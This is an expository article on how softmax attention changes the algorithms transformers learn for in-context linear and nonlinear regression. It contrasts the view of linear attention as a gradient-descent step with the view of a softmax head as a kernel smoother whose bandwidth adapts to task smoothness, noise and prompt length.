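# How softmax attention changes the algorithms transformers learn for in-context regression

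## What is in-context regression, and why was it first explained as gradient descent?

In in-context regression, a model receives a prompt containing example pairs, each an input and a number, followed by one more input. It then predicts the number that goes with that last input. The model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, do not change during this process, so it can learn from the new examples only in its single pass over the prompt.

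In-context regression grew out of work on language models. A large language model given a few French words with their English translations, then another French word, will usually supply the translation. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is difficult to study in ordinary text because it is hard to tell whether the model worked out the task from the examples or already knew it. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) replaced the word pairs with inputs and outputs of random mathematical functions. The experimenter then knows the function behind every prompt, and often also knows the best possible answer and can measure how far the model's answer is from it.

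### The task

In each training step, the experimenter draws a random function f, random inputs x₁ to xₙ and a query q, and computes the labels yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The model receives the n pairs, called the context, along with the query, and outputs a guess for f(q). The loss is the squared difference between the guess and f(q), and the training step adjusts the weights to lower it. Each prompt uses a new function, called a pretraining task, so only a general method for turning pairs into predictions will do well on all of them. The model is then tested on functions that did not appear in training.

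In their main experiment, Garg and colleagues used linear functions f(x) = w·x, where x and w are lists of 20 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". They trained a 12-layer transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. They scaled the error so that always answering zero gives 1. With 20 examples, just enough to determine the 20 unknown weights, the trained model's error was 0.02, and with 40 examples it was 0.0006.

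Memorization cannot explain this. The model saw 32 million weight vectors in training, and picking the best of them for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. So the network was computing something from the examples, and the next question was what. *In-Context Learning in Linear vs. Quadratic Attention Models* (Goel, Kohli and Somvanshi, 2026) still used a smaller version of this set-up, with five-dimensional inputs and ten pairs.

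### What a statistician would do with the same examples

Statistics has several standard methods for this problem, and most of the later argument is about which of them a transformer resembles. For example, the context might contain three pairs with one-dimensional inputs, (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 5), and the query might be 4.

Ordinary least squares chooses the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². In this example w = 28/14 = 2, so the prediction is 8.

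Ridge regression adds a penalty λ|w|² for large weights. Its solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the context inputs, y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 2, the example gives w = 28/16 = 1.75 and a prediction of 7. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which helps when the labels are noisy. If each w is drawn from a standard Gaussian and the label noise has variance σ², then ridge regression with λ = σ² is the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no method has a lower average error.

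The nearest-neighbour rule returns the label of the context input closest to the query, without fitting a line. Here 3 is closest to 4, so the prediction is 5. A common variant averages the labels of the k closest points.

A kernel smoother, also known as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, averages all the labels but gives nearby ones more weight, for instance a weight proportional to exp(−r²/h) at distance r. The bandwidth h sets how wide the averaging region is. With a tiny bandwidth the example gives 5, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. With a huge one it gives the plain average of the labels, about 4.33. It cannot give 8 at any bandwidth, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest labels.

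Choosing a bandwidth means trading bias against variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many draws of the data. Variance is how much the prediction varies from one draw to the next. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose we want to estimate the temperature in a mountain village with no thermometer. Averaging every weather station in the country cancels out the errors of individual instruments, so the variance is low, but the result is a lowland temperature, so the bias is large. Using only the nearest station removes most of the bias, but the estimate then includes all of that instrument's error. The penalty in ridge regression also adds some bias to reduce variance.

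Garg and colleagues found that their transformer tracked least squares and easily beat the nearest-neighbour rule. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless linear functions of eight variables and compared its predictions with those of nearest neighbours, ridge regression, a single step of gradient descent and least squares. Least squares was by far the best match. The best match changed with the depth of the network and the noise in the labels, and large, deep networks approached the Bayes-optimal predictor.

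Matching outputs is limited evidence of which method a transformer uses, though, because solving an equation and improving a guess in small steps can both give the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues proved that some setting of a transformer's weights carries out a gradient step, and another updates a ridge solution with one new example. These proofs show that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. To study what training finds, theorists turned to a much smaller network.

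### How an attention head makes a prediction

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt. Each position holds a token, which is a vector. Most theoretical papers concatenate each input with its label, so the context tokens are (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the last token is (q, 0), with 0 in place of the unknown label.

An attention head uses three learned matrices to compute a key, a query and a value vector from each token. ("Query" also refers to the input whose output the model must predict.) The dot product of a context token's key and the last token's query is a similarity score. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its score.

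For regression the useful arrangement is simple. Keys and queries depend only on the inputs, and values only on the labels. The key and query matrices then merge into a single key–query matrix M, and the score of context point i is xᵢ·Mq. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights:

ŷ = a Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·Mq)

Softmax attention, the kind in ordinary transformers, first takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

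ŷ = a Σᵢ yᵢ exp(xᵢ·Mq) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·Mq)

The output weight a is also learned. In the three-pair example with M = 1/4, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. Linear attention weights the labels by these scores. Softmax attention first converts the scores to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which are positive and add to one.

The two formulas look similar, but they handle negative scores and the scale of M differently. A context input that points away from the query has a negative score. Linear attention subtracts its label, which is sensible for a linear function because f(−x) = −f(x), while softmax gives the label a small positive weight. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Learning with Transformers* that doubling M leaves the relative weights of the labels unchanged under linear attention but shifts weight towards the highest scores under softmax.

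### One gradient step in one head

Gradient descent is the standard way to fit a model. Start from some weights, work out the direction in which the loss falls fastest, move a little way in that direction, and repeat. To fit a linear model to the context, take the loss

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 the first term in the bracket vanishes and the gradient is −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. A step of size η against the gradient therefore lands at w₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query is

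w₁·q = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·q)

This exactly matches the linear-attention formula for every prompt when M is the identity matrix and a = η/n. In the small example, a step size of 0.15 gives w₁ = 1.4 and a prediction of 5.6, part of the way from zero to the least-squares answer of 8.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, published the construction in a slightly more general form. Their layer also updates the context tokens, replacing each label with the part that the step has left unexplained. A second layer can then take a second step from there. On this basis they put forward a broad hypothesis, that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn from their prompts by gradient descent on a loss that they build from the prompt itself.

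### What training finds

There was good evidence that a single linear head learns to perform gradient descent. A head trained on noiseless tasks with ten-dimensional inputs and ten context pairs was compared, on 10,000 new tasks, with one gradient step whose size had been tuned. The two had matching errors and produced matching linear functions from each context. Apart from a scaling factor, the trained matrices looked like the ones constructed to perform a gradient step, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a head that worked equally well. Perhaps the strongest evidence came from changing the range of the inputs after training. The head and the gradient step got worse in the same way, which is hard to explain if they only happened to agree on data like the training data.

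Theorems followed within months. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, took Gaussian inputs, Gaussian weight vectors and no noise, and worked out which weights give a single linear head the lowest possible training loss. The answer is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the step separately in each direction. Where the inputs have variance λᵢ, the scale is

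1 / (λᵢ + (λᵢ + Σₖ λₖ)/n)

The step is smaller in directions where the inputs vary a lot. The part divided by n shrinks the step when the context is short, much as the ridge penalty does. If all variances equal 1, the update reduces to the plain gradient step with η = n/(n + d + 1), where d is the number of input dimensions.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) reached the same kind of result with noisy labels in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. They rewrote the training loss as a constant plus the squared distance between the head's implied weight vector and the ridge-regression solution, so training pushes the head towards this Bayes-optimal answer. Computing that answer requires inverting a matrix built from the context, but a single linear head can only multiply and add. The nearest it can get, on average over prompts, is one gradient step.

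Mahankali and colleagues also changed the tasks so that the labels come from a nonlinear function, such as a randomly drawn neural network. As long as the family of functions looks the same after rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the labels, the best linear head still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, though perhaps with a different step size. They attribute this to the architecture, which cannot use any richer structure in the labels. That explanation seems right. It makes the gradient-descent result robust, but it also means we can infer little from it about what a more flexible kind of attention would do with the same tasks.

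The loss is not convex, so training could in principle get stuck at weights worse than the best ones. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) showed in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that, for one linear head, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches a global minimum from a suitable starting point. They also derived the resulting predictor, which is again a preconditioned gradient step.

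In their formula, the preconditioner depends on the spread of the inputs in the training prompts and is fixed in the weights, so it cannot adapt to a new prompt. Doubling every input in a test prompt therefore makes the prediction about four times too large when the context is long. Training on prompts with varied input spreads did not fix this. Larger transformers with softmax attention did better in their experiments, an early hint that the one-head account was incomplete.

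A single step of gradient descent predicts poorly. On noiseless Gaussian tasks with all variances equal to 1, its average squared error with the best step size is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always answering zero, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. For 20 dimensions, that is 0.51 with 20 examples and 0.34 with 40, compared with 0.02 and 0.0006 for the 12-layer transformer. Garg and colleagues had already included a version of this predictor among their baselines, describing it as an average of the products yᵢxᵢ rather than as gradient descent, and it did far worse than their model. Gradient descent can therefore explain the large networks only if they take many steps.

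Ahn and colleagues supplied part of that case by proving that, for two linear layers with weights restricted to a certain form, the loss is lowest when the layers carry out two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. Their result for deeper networks is weaker. Some weights that carry out one preconditioned gradient step per layer bring the gradient of the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but this does not prove that they minimize the loss. When they trained three-layer networks, the weights settled into this pattern and the loss came close to zero.

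### The missing softmax

These theorems share several assumptions. The inputs are Gaussian, each token already contains both an input and its label, and the training functions are linear, except in the nonlinear case of Mahankali and colleagues. Most importantly, the attention has no softmax. Researchers dropped it to make the mathematics tractable, and Ahn and colleagues listed its effect among the open questions.

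The term "linear attention" can make this change seem smaller than it is, because engineers also use it for fast variants that keep the weights positive and divide by their sum. Goel and colleagues compared one of these variants with softmax attention and found similar errors at six layers, 0.030 and 0.037. That result does not carry over to the linear attention in the theorems, which does neither.

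Almost all language models in practical use keep the softmax, and there were early reasons to suspect that it matters. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax head to match one gradient step. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) later found, in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, that one softmax head learns a kernel smoother, while several together come close to a gradient step. Does training still lead to the same algorithm with softmax attention?

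## What does one softmax attention head compute on a regression prompt?

A head's output depends on the attention formula and the weights learned in training. When every input has the same norm and the values are the labels, the formula makes a softmax head a Gaussian kernel smoother, a weighted average that statisticians have used since the 1960s. This follows from a few lines of algebra and assumes nothing about training.

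### From similarity scores to distances

A softmax head with output weight 1 predicts

ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(xᵢ·Mq) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·Mq)

Suppose that M = wI with w positive, so each score is w times a dot product. Suppose also that every input, including the query, has length 1, which puts them all on the unit sphere. The squared distance between a context input and the query is then

‖x − q‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖q‖² − 2x·q = 2 − 2x·q

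Halving both sides and rearranging gives x·q = 1 − ½‖x − q‖². A high score therefore means a short distance. Putting this into the exponential gives

exp(w x·q) = exp(w) · exp(−(w/2)‖x − q‖²)

The factor exp(w) is the same for every context point, so it cancels when the head divides by the sum. The prediction becomes

ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−(w/2)‖xᵢ − q‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−(w/2)‖xⱼ − q‖²)

A Gaussian kernel smoother with bandwidth h gives a point at distance r a weight proportional to exp(−r²/2h²). Matching the exponents gives h = w^(−1/2), so the bandwidth is 1 when w = 1 and 0.1 when w = 100. Collins and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−r²/h), which makes the bandwidth 2/w.

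Engineers more often talk about attention temperature, a number τ that divides the scores before the softmax. Dividing by τ is the same as setting w = 1/τ, so the bandwidth is √τ. A larger M is therefore equivalent to a lower temperature or a narrower bandwidth.

Standard transformers divide every score by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the dot product of two random d-dimensional vectors has variance d, and the division brings it back to 1. For unit-length keys, *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) equates this scaling with a bandwidth of d^(1/4). With 64 dimensions the bandwidth is 2.83, which is larger than 2, the greatest distance between two points on the unit sphere. The nearest point would therefore get at most 1.28 times the weight of the farthest. Without some further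 learned scale, a head with unit-length keys and queries can do little more than take a roughly uniform average.

The interpretation of attention as a kernel smoother predates the theory of in-context regression. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) used it to compare existing attention variants and design new ones.

### Three points on a circle

Suppose the query is at 0° on the unit circle and three context points are at 30°, 90° and 180°, with labels 1, 2 and 4. Their dot products with the query are the cosines of these angles, 0.87, 0 and −1.

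With w = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 2.38, 1 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 3.75, gives weights of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10, and the prediction is about 1.56. The distance formula gives the same weights. The points lie 0.52, 1.41 and 2 from the query, so their Gaussian weights are 0.87, 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10.

| w | Bandwidth | Softmax weights at 30°, 90°, 180° | Softmax prediction | Linear-attention prediction |
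|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63, 0.27, 0.10 | 1.56 | −3.13 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.93, 0.07, 0.003 | 1.08 | −9.40 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.9998, 0.0002, 0.0000 | 1.00 | −31.34 |

As w rises from 0 to 10, the softmax head goes from returning the plain mean of the labels to returning the nearest label almost exactly. Collins and colleagues point out that if every training function is constant, M = 0 is the best choice, because a plain average cancels the most label noise. If the functions change so fast that only the closest label is informative, a very large w is better.

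Linear attention predicts −3.13w. At every w, the relative weights on the labels are 0.87 for the nearest point, 0 for the point at 90° and −1 for the point on the far side of the circle, so the far point's weight is always larger in magnitude than the nearest point's. The prediction is negative for every positive w, so it never falls within the labels' range of 1 to 4.

A negative prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. Fitting a linear function with no intercept to these three points by least squares gives −2.5 at the query, and linear attention gives the same value with w = 0.8. The softmax head cannot predict a negative value at any w, because all three labels are positive.

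### What dividing by the sum does

*A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) traces this limit to the denominator, which makes the output a weighted average of the labels and so keeps it within their range. An output weight a multiplies both ends of that range by a, so a = 2 would allow predictions from 2 to 8 in the example.

Rescaling stops a softmax head from reproducing constant functions. If every label is 5, the head predicts 5 wherever the inputs lie when a = 1, but 10 when a = 2. Linear attention doesn't reproduce constant functions in general either. When all three labels are 5, it predicts −0.67w, which depends on how the context points are arranged.

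Dividing by the sum also removes the direct dependence on context length. If every example pair appears twice in the prompt, the softmax prediction does not change, because its numerator and denominator both double, while the linear prediction doubles to −6.27w. The gradient-descent construction therefore needs an output weight of η/n, which is right for only one prompt length. A softmax head doesn't need this correction, but its best bandwidth still depends on n, because a longer context has more points close to the query.

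Even after the division, many distant points can together outweigh a close one, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Suppose w = 3, with one context point exactly at the query and 1,000 at the opposite point of the sphere. The close point has an exponential of about 20, and the distant ones have about 0.05 each, or 50 in total, so the distant points get about 70% of the weight.

### When inputs have different lengths

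Most of the theory of linear attention uses Gaussian inputs, which vary in length. The same algebra then leaves an extra factor:

exp(w x·q) = exp(w‖q‖²/2) · exp(w‖x‖²/2) · exp(−(w/2)‖x − q‖²)

The factor that depends only on the query is the same for every context point, so it cancels when softmax normalizes the weights. A softmax head is therefore a Gaussian kernel smoother with the weight of each context point x multiplied by exp(w‖x‖²/2). If two points are equally far from the query, the one with the larger norm gets more weight.

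A softmax head can weight points very differently from a Gaussian smoother. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the query is 2, and w = 1. A Gaussian smoother gives the three points weights of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, while the softmax head gives them 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The head puts most of its weight on the input 3, even though the input 2 equals the query. Increasing w shifts even more weight to 3, because the head concentrates on the point with the highest score, which for a positive query is always the largest input.

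Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, note a related difference between softmax attention and a Gaussian smoother. Shifting all the points and the query by the same amount can change softmax attention's prediction but not the smoother's, which depends only on distances. In the circle example, shifting everything by 2 in the direction of the query lowers the softmax prediction at w = 1 from 1.56 to 1.08, the same effect as tripling w.

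*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives a Bayesian interpretation of the extra factor. Suppose the query is a copy of one of the context inputs with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added. If every input is equally likely to be the source before we see the query, then by Bayes' rule their probabilities given the query are exactly the Gaussian smoother's weights. To get the softmax weights, the prior probability of each input must be proportional to exp(‖x‖²/2σ²). With inputs 1, 2 and 3 and σ² = 1, that prior puts 91% on the input 3. It is hard to think of a regression problem where this prior would be reasonable.

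The size of this effect depends on w and on how much the inputs vary in length. For the 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs that Garg and colleagues used, the squared length averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 6.3. An input whose squared length is one standard deviation above average gets an extra factor of 24 at w = 1, but only 1.4 at w = 0.1.

The mismatch is also easy to avoid. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that practical implementations often scale keys to unit length, which restores the exact match. Another way is to add two coordinates to the tokens, so that each key contains −½‖x‖² and each query contains a 1 in the matching position. The score then becomes x·q − ½‖x‖², and the unwanted factor disappears. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves more generally that, after a suitable nonlinear embedding of the inputs,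 one softmax block computes the Gaussian smoother exactly, whatever the lengths of the input vectors. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) uses a similar approach to build a whole transformer, in which the earlier layers prepare the tokens and the last attention layer does the averaging with no approximation error.

### Other choices of M

M need not be a multiple of the identity. For unit-length context inputs, the weights for any M are proportional to exp(−½‖x − Mq‖²). The head is still a Gaussian smoother, with a bandwidth of 1, but it is centred on the point Mq instead of on q. (With M = wI the centre lies at distance w along the direction of the query, and on the sphere this works out the same as a narrower window around q.)

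M can therefore center the attention window in the wrong place. If M rotates the query by 90° and multiplies it by 10, the head outputs 1.99 in the circle example, which is nearly the label of the point at 90°. The head still computes a kernel smoother, but evaluates it at the rotated query instead of the original one.

M can also stretch some directions more than others, which makes the window narrower in those directions. *DiScoFormer* (2025), a study of how transformers can estimate probability densities, covers this case. The head matches a Gaussian smoother exactly when x·Mx, the squared length as measured by M, is the same for all context inputs. Otherwise the extra factor for long inputs reappears, with x·Mx in place of w‖x‖².

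### Kernels that reach zero

Many kernels in classical statistics, unlike the Gaussian, have a finite width, so points beyond a certain distance get no weight. Santos and colleagues showed that several of these kernels correspond to known forms of sparse attention, which sets some attention weights to exactly zero.

The simplest is the Epanechnikov kernel, whose weight is 1 − r²/h² up to distance h and zero beyond it. On the unit sphere, r² = 2 − 2x·q, so the weight is a straight-line function of the score, cut off at zero. A head that replaces the exponential with this function and still divides by the sum is an Epanechnikov smoother. In the circle example with h = 1.5, the weights are 0.89, 0.11 and 0, and the prediction is 1.11.

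A fixed width fails when no point is inside the window. With h = 0.5, the nearest of the three points is 0.52 away, so the head divides zero by zero. Sparsemax, an existing alternative to softmax, avoids this by adjusting the width for each query until the thresholded scores add up to one. In the example, at temperature 1, the width is 1.46 and the prediction is 1.07. Raising the Epanechnikov weight to the second or third power gives the biweight and triweight kernels, which correspond to members of a family of attention functions called α-entmax. As the power grows without limit, the attention function approaches softmax and the kernel approaches the Gaussian. Averaging the k highest-scoring values equally is the k-nearest-neighbour rule.

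Santos and colleagues tested these kernels in Memory Mosaics, a transformer-like network that performs kernel smoothing explicitly. In one test, the network had to infer the rules of an artificial language from sample strings. After 1,000 training examples, it predicted the last symbol correctly 93.9% of the time with the Gaussian kernel and 94.2% with sparsemax. Accuracy was 84.3% with a fixed-width Epanechnikov kernel and 84.6% with a plain average of the 16 nearest neighbours.

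The gap was wider on prompts longer than those in training. On a task of recalling stored values, an adaptive triweight kernel was right 61% of the time at 32 times the training length, compared with 27% for a Gaussian restricted to the 32 nearest points. These were small models on symbolic tasks, so the results are weak evidence about predicting numbers. Still, they suggest that the choice of kernel matters less than whether the window adapts, at least until the prompt becomes very long.

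### The formula does not depend on training

Everything so far follows from the softmax formula, so it applies to a head with random weights as well as to a trained one. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, left a single softmax layer untrained, with random Gaussian weights, and replaced the ordinary example pairs with vectors built by solving linear equations. The equations make each vector's score equal the exponent of a Gaussian kernel. A solution exists for almost every draw of the random weights, and the untrained layer then closely approximates a kernel smoother. However, building the vectors requires knowing the weights. Raw example pairs would not work, since a random M would usually centre the window somewhere unhelpful.

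The formulas above leave out the last token's attention to itself, which an ordinary transformer allows. This token has 0 in place of a label and is at distance zero from itself, so it is its own nearest neighbour. Including this term in the circle example lowers the prediction from 1.56 to 0.90 at w = 1, and from 1.00 to 0.21 at w = 10. Hsu and Lai suppress the term by adding a constant to the scores of all the prompt vectors, while Collins and colleagues sum over the context only.

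The algebra does not determine M. Depending on M, the same formula can give a plain mean, a nearest-neighbour rule or a smoother centred on the wrong point. It also does not rule out gradient descent, because kernel gradient descent can produce similar averages. Which of these a trained head computes depends on the M it learns, and so on the pretraining tasks.

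## Does training fit the attention window to the smoothness of the functions?

For a single softmax head, the weights with the lowest training loss have an attention window suited to the pretraining tasks. Collins and colleagues proved that the best window is narrow when the functions change quickly or the prompt holds many examples, and wide when the labels are noisy. But the window is part of the weights, so it stays the same for every prompt, even when a prompt's function is much smoother or steeper than those in training.

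### One head and two families of functions

Collins and colleagues fix the head's output weight at 1, leaving only M to learn. They look for the M that gives the lowest average squared error over all possible prompts, but do not study whether training reaches it. The inputs come uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, or from a stretched copy of it. Stretching makes little difference because the best M contains the inverse of the stretch, which cancels it, so what follows assumes the plain sphere.

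The pretraining tasks come from two families. An affine task is f(x) = l(v·x) + b, where v is a random direction and the slope l and offset b are random numbers between −L and L. A two-sided ReLU task joins two such pieces with different slopes:

f(x) = l₁ max(v·x, 0) + l₂ max(−v·x, 0) + b

It has one slope on one side of the sphere and a different slope on the other, with a kink in between. In both families, L is the steepest slope a task can have. Most tasks are flatter, and the average size of l is L/2.

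Rotating the inputs leaves both function families unchanged, and nearby points tend to have similar function values. Collins and colleagues use these two facts to show that the best M has the form wI. Any other M would centre the window away from the query, where the labels are less informative about the answer. The only free parameter is therefore w, which sets the bandwidth to w^(−1/2).

### Why steeper functions need a narrower window

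The loss is exactly the sum of the error that the head would make with noise-free labels, which is mostly bias, and the variance that label noise adds.

A simplified window shows how each part depends on w. Suppose that the head averages equally over all context points within a distance h = w^(−1/2) of the query and ignores the rest. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lh over that distance, so the squared bias is at most L²h², or L²/w. Up to a constant factor, about nh^d of the n points fall inside the window. Averaging k noisy labels leaves a variance of σ²/k, so the noise part is about σ²/(nh^d), or σ²w^(d/2)/n. The total is

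L²/w + σ²w^(d/2)/n

With d = 5, n = 1,000 and L = σ = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the bias term is 1 and the noise term is 0.001 at w = 1. At w = 20 they are 0.05 and 1.79. Their sum is smallest near w = 5.5, where the terms are 0.18 and 0.07. If L rises to 3, the best w increases to about 10.4.

In general, the minimum lies at a w proportional to Λ^(2/(d+2)), where Λ = nL²/σ². In a February 2024 talk, Collins and colleagues said that the best w goes to 0 when the noise is overwhelming and grows without limit when n does or when L is much larger than σ.

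### How much the theorem pins down

The calculation above uses a hard-edged window and only an upper limit on the bias. Collins and colleagues prove a theorem for the real softmax head, which gives a range for the best w instead of a single value. For two-sided ReLU tasks, w lies between Λ^(1/(d+2)) and Λ^(2/(d+2)), up to constant factors that depend only on d. For affine tasks, the lower end is Λ^(1/(d+4)), but the main text and the appendix give different exponents for the upper end. The proof supports 2(d+2)/(d(d+4)), while the theorem as printed has 2(d+2)/((d+1)(d+4)), a slightly stronger bound.

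The dependence on Λ becomes very weak in high dimensions. The table shows how much the two ReLU bounds change when L grows tenfold and all else is fixed.

| Input dimension d | Lower bound on w rises by a factor of | Upper bound on w rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

The gap between the bounds is also wide. With d = 5 and Λ = 1,000,000, they allow any w from about 7 to about 52, again ignoring constants, which corresponds to a bandwidth between 0.37 and 0.14. Taken alone, the bounds prove that steeper tasks give a narrower window only when the new Λ exceeds the square of the old one, because otherwise the two ranges of w overlap. Starting from a Λ of 1,000,000, that requires an L 1,000 times larger.

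A simpler argument settles the direction. In both families, changing L just multiplies every function by a constant. The noise-free error is therefore L²S(w), where S does not depend on L, and the noise part is σ²V(w). Finding the best w means minimizing

S(w) + (σ²/L²) V(w)

Collins and colleagues prove that V rises with w. The factor σ²/L² is the weight on V, and lowering that weight never lowers V at the best w. So the best w never falls when L rises and never rises when σ rises, for any prompt length and with no hidden constants. The argument doesn't cover n, which changes both S and V, so the bounds are still necessary for n.

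Part of the gap seems avoidable. For affine functions, the slopes on opposite sides of the query cancel in the average, so bias comes only from the curvature of the sphere. If a query is at the top of the unit circle with one context point 30° to each side, the average of the two labels is the function's value at the midpoint between the points, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the query. With the points at 15°, the midpoint is 0.97 of the way, so halving the window cuts the error to about a quarter. The squared bias is then of order L²/w², and balancing it against the noise gives a w of order Λ^(2/(d+4)). For long prompts, the bounds that Collins and colleagues derive for the two parts of the loss support this value from above and below. Their range for affine tasks is wider because the proof takes the loss at this w to be of order L²Λ^(−2/(d+4)), whereas substituting w gives L²Λ^(−4/(d+4)).

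For ReLU tasks, the gap comes from the kink. The proof bounds the squared bias above by L²/w, which holds for every Lipschitz function, and below by L²/w², which comes from affine functions. A ReLU task has a bias of order Lh only when the query is within about h of the kink, which is true for roughly a fraction h of queries. The average squared bias is then roughly L²h³, or L²/w^(3/2). This estimate puts the best w near Λ^(2/(d+3)), inside the proven range.

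(The exponents may also be off by one dimension. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions has only d − 1 dimensions, so the number of points near the query should scale with h^(d−1), while the proof uses h^d. Correcting this would shift the exponents slightly without changing any of the directions.)

### Does a trained head behave this way?

Collins and colleagues trained single heads with d = 5. The defaults were L = 1, σ = 0.01 and n = 20, and they varied one of these three at a time. Each run took 2,000 steps, with one new task per step, and was repeated 10 times. They used the Adam optimizer, a version of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight. Besides ReLU tasks, they used cosine tasks, f(x) = cos(L v·x), which the theorem does not cover. In some runs that varied L, they spread the inputs unevenly over the sphere.

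The results went in the predicted directions. M increased with L (set to 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2) for both kinds of task and both kinds of input. M grew faster with longer prompts (n from 5 to 500) and more slowly with noisier labels (σ from 0 to 10).

These runs are better seen as an extension of the theorem than as a check of it. For d = 5, the explicit constants in the proof's noise bound permit no value of w until the prompt has roughly 170,000 examples, and the longest prompt in the experiments had 500. The pattern's appearance in such short prompts is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

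The curves also show M as it grew during training, so its values may differ from where it would settle. The size of M reached about 100 in the runs that varied L but stayed at about 5 or below in the runs that varied σ and n. Steeper tasks may explain some of the difference, but the runs that varied L also started with a learning rate ten times higher (0.1 against 0.01). If the weights had reached the minimum of the loss, the learning rate would hardly affect the size of M.

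Another limit is that the key and query matrices shared weights to speed up training. M then cannot turn a query by more than 90°, so the experiments are a weak test of whether training learns to centre the window on the query. Collins and colleagues cite an observation from outside this setting that gives some support for such centring. Trockman and Kolter observed that the attention matrices of trained transformers are often close to a multiple of the identity.

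Li, Duan and Liang (2025) later studied the training path itself in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, analysing plain gradient descent on one softmax head, starting from M = 0. Their tasks are functions with Lipschitz constant L that also vary by an amount of order L between some of the inputs. Every input is a copy of one of K fixed vectors, the labels have no noise, and the prompt is long enough to contain each vector many times. The head's total weight on exact copies of the query rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches 1, and the error gets close to zero within a polynomial number of steps.

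In that setting the final window is as narrow as possible for every L, because the prompt always contains a noise-free copy of the answer. This agrees with Collins and colleagues in the limit σ = 0. But we still have no proof that gradient descent finds an intermediate window when the labels are noisy, which is the case where the smoothness of the functions matters most. L does affect how training proceeds. Below a threshold the gradients are small and training can take large steps, and above it the gradients are large and the steps must be smaller. M in the earlier experiments may therefore have been larger for steep tasks only because it grew faster. Those runs used Adam, though, which evens out differences in gradient size, so an explanation based on plain gradient descent may not apply to them.

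### Tasks steeper or smoother than those in training

If the head learns only a window width from the pretraining tasks, it should do as well on a new family of functions with the same Lipschitz constant L as on the old one. Collins and colleagues prove a version of this. A head with the best weights for ReLU tasks has an error of at most order L²/Λ^(1/(d+2)) on any function with Lipschitz constant L. The bound shrinks slowly as the prompt gets longer. In five dimensions, halving it takes 128 times as many examples.

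They also give lower bounds for ReLU tasks with a different constant L′. For L′ above L, the error is at least of order L′²/Λ^(2/(d+2)). For L′ below L, it is at least of order Λ^(d/(2(d+2)))/n, which does not depend on L′. (This second bound seems to lack a factor σ², because the noise part of the loss must vanish when the labels have no noise.)

They conclude that a matching L is both sufficient and necessary for good transfer. Sufficiency is well supported, but the claim of necessity needs qualification. With w fixed, the error on ReLU tasks with constant L′ is exactly L′²S(w) + σ²V(w), which falls as L′ falls. So a head trained on steep functions has lower error on smooth ones than on its own training tasks, though a wider window would reduce the error on the smooth ones further.

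That loss can still be large. Suppose the test functions are constant, d = 5, and Λ was 1,000,000 during training. Ignoring constant factors, the head's error is then at least 139 times that of a plain average over the whole prompt, because the head uses only about one example in 139.

When the test functions are steeper than the training functions, the head also gets worse in absolute terms. If they are ten times steeper, the noise-free part of its error grows exactly 100-fold. Collins and colleagues estimate that the error of a head trained on the steeper functions would grow as L′^(2d/(d+2)), which is about 27-fold in five dimensions.

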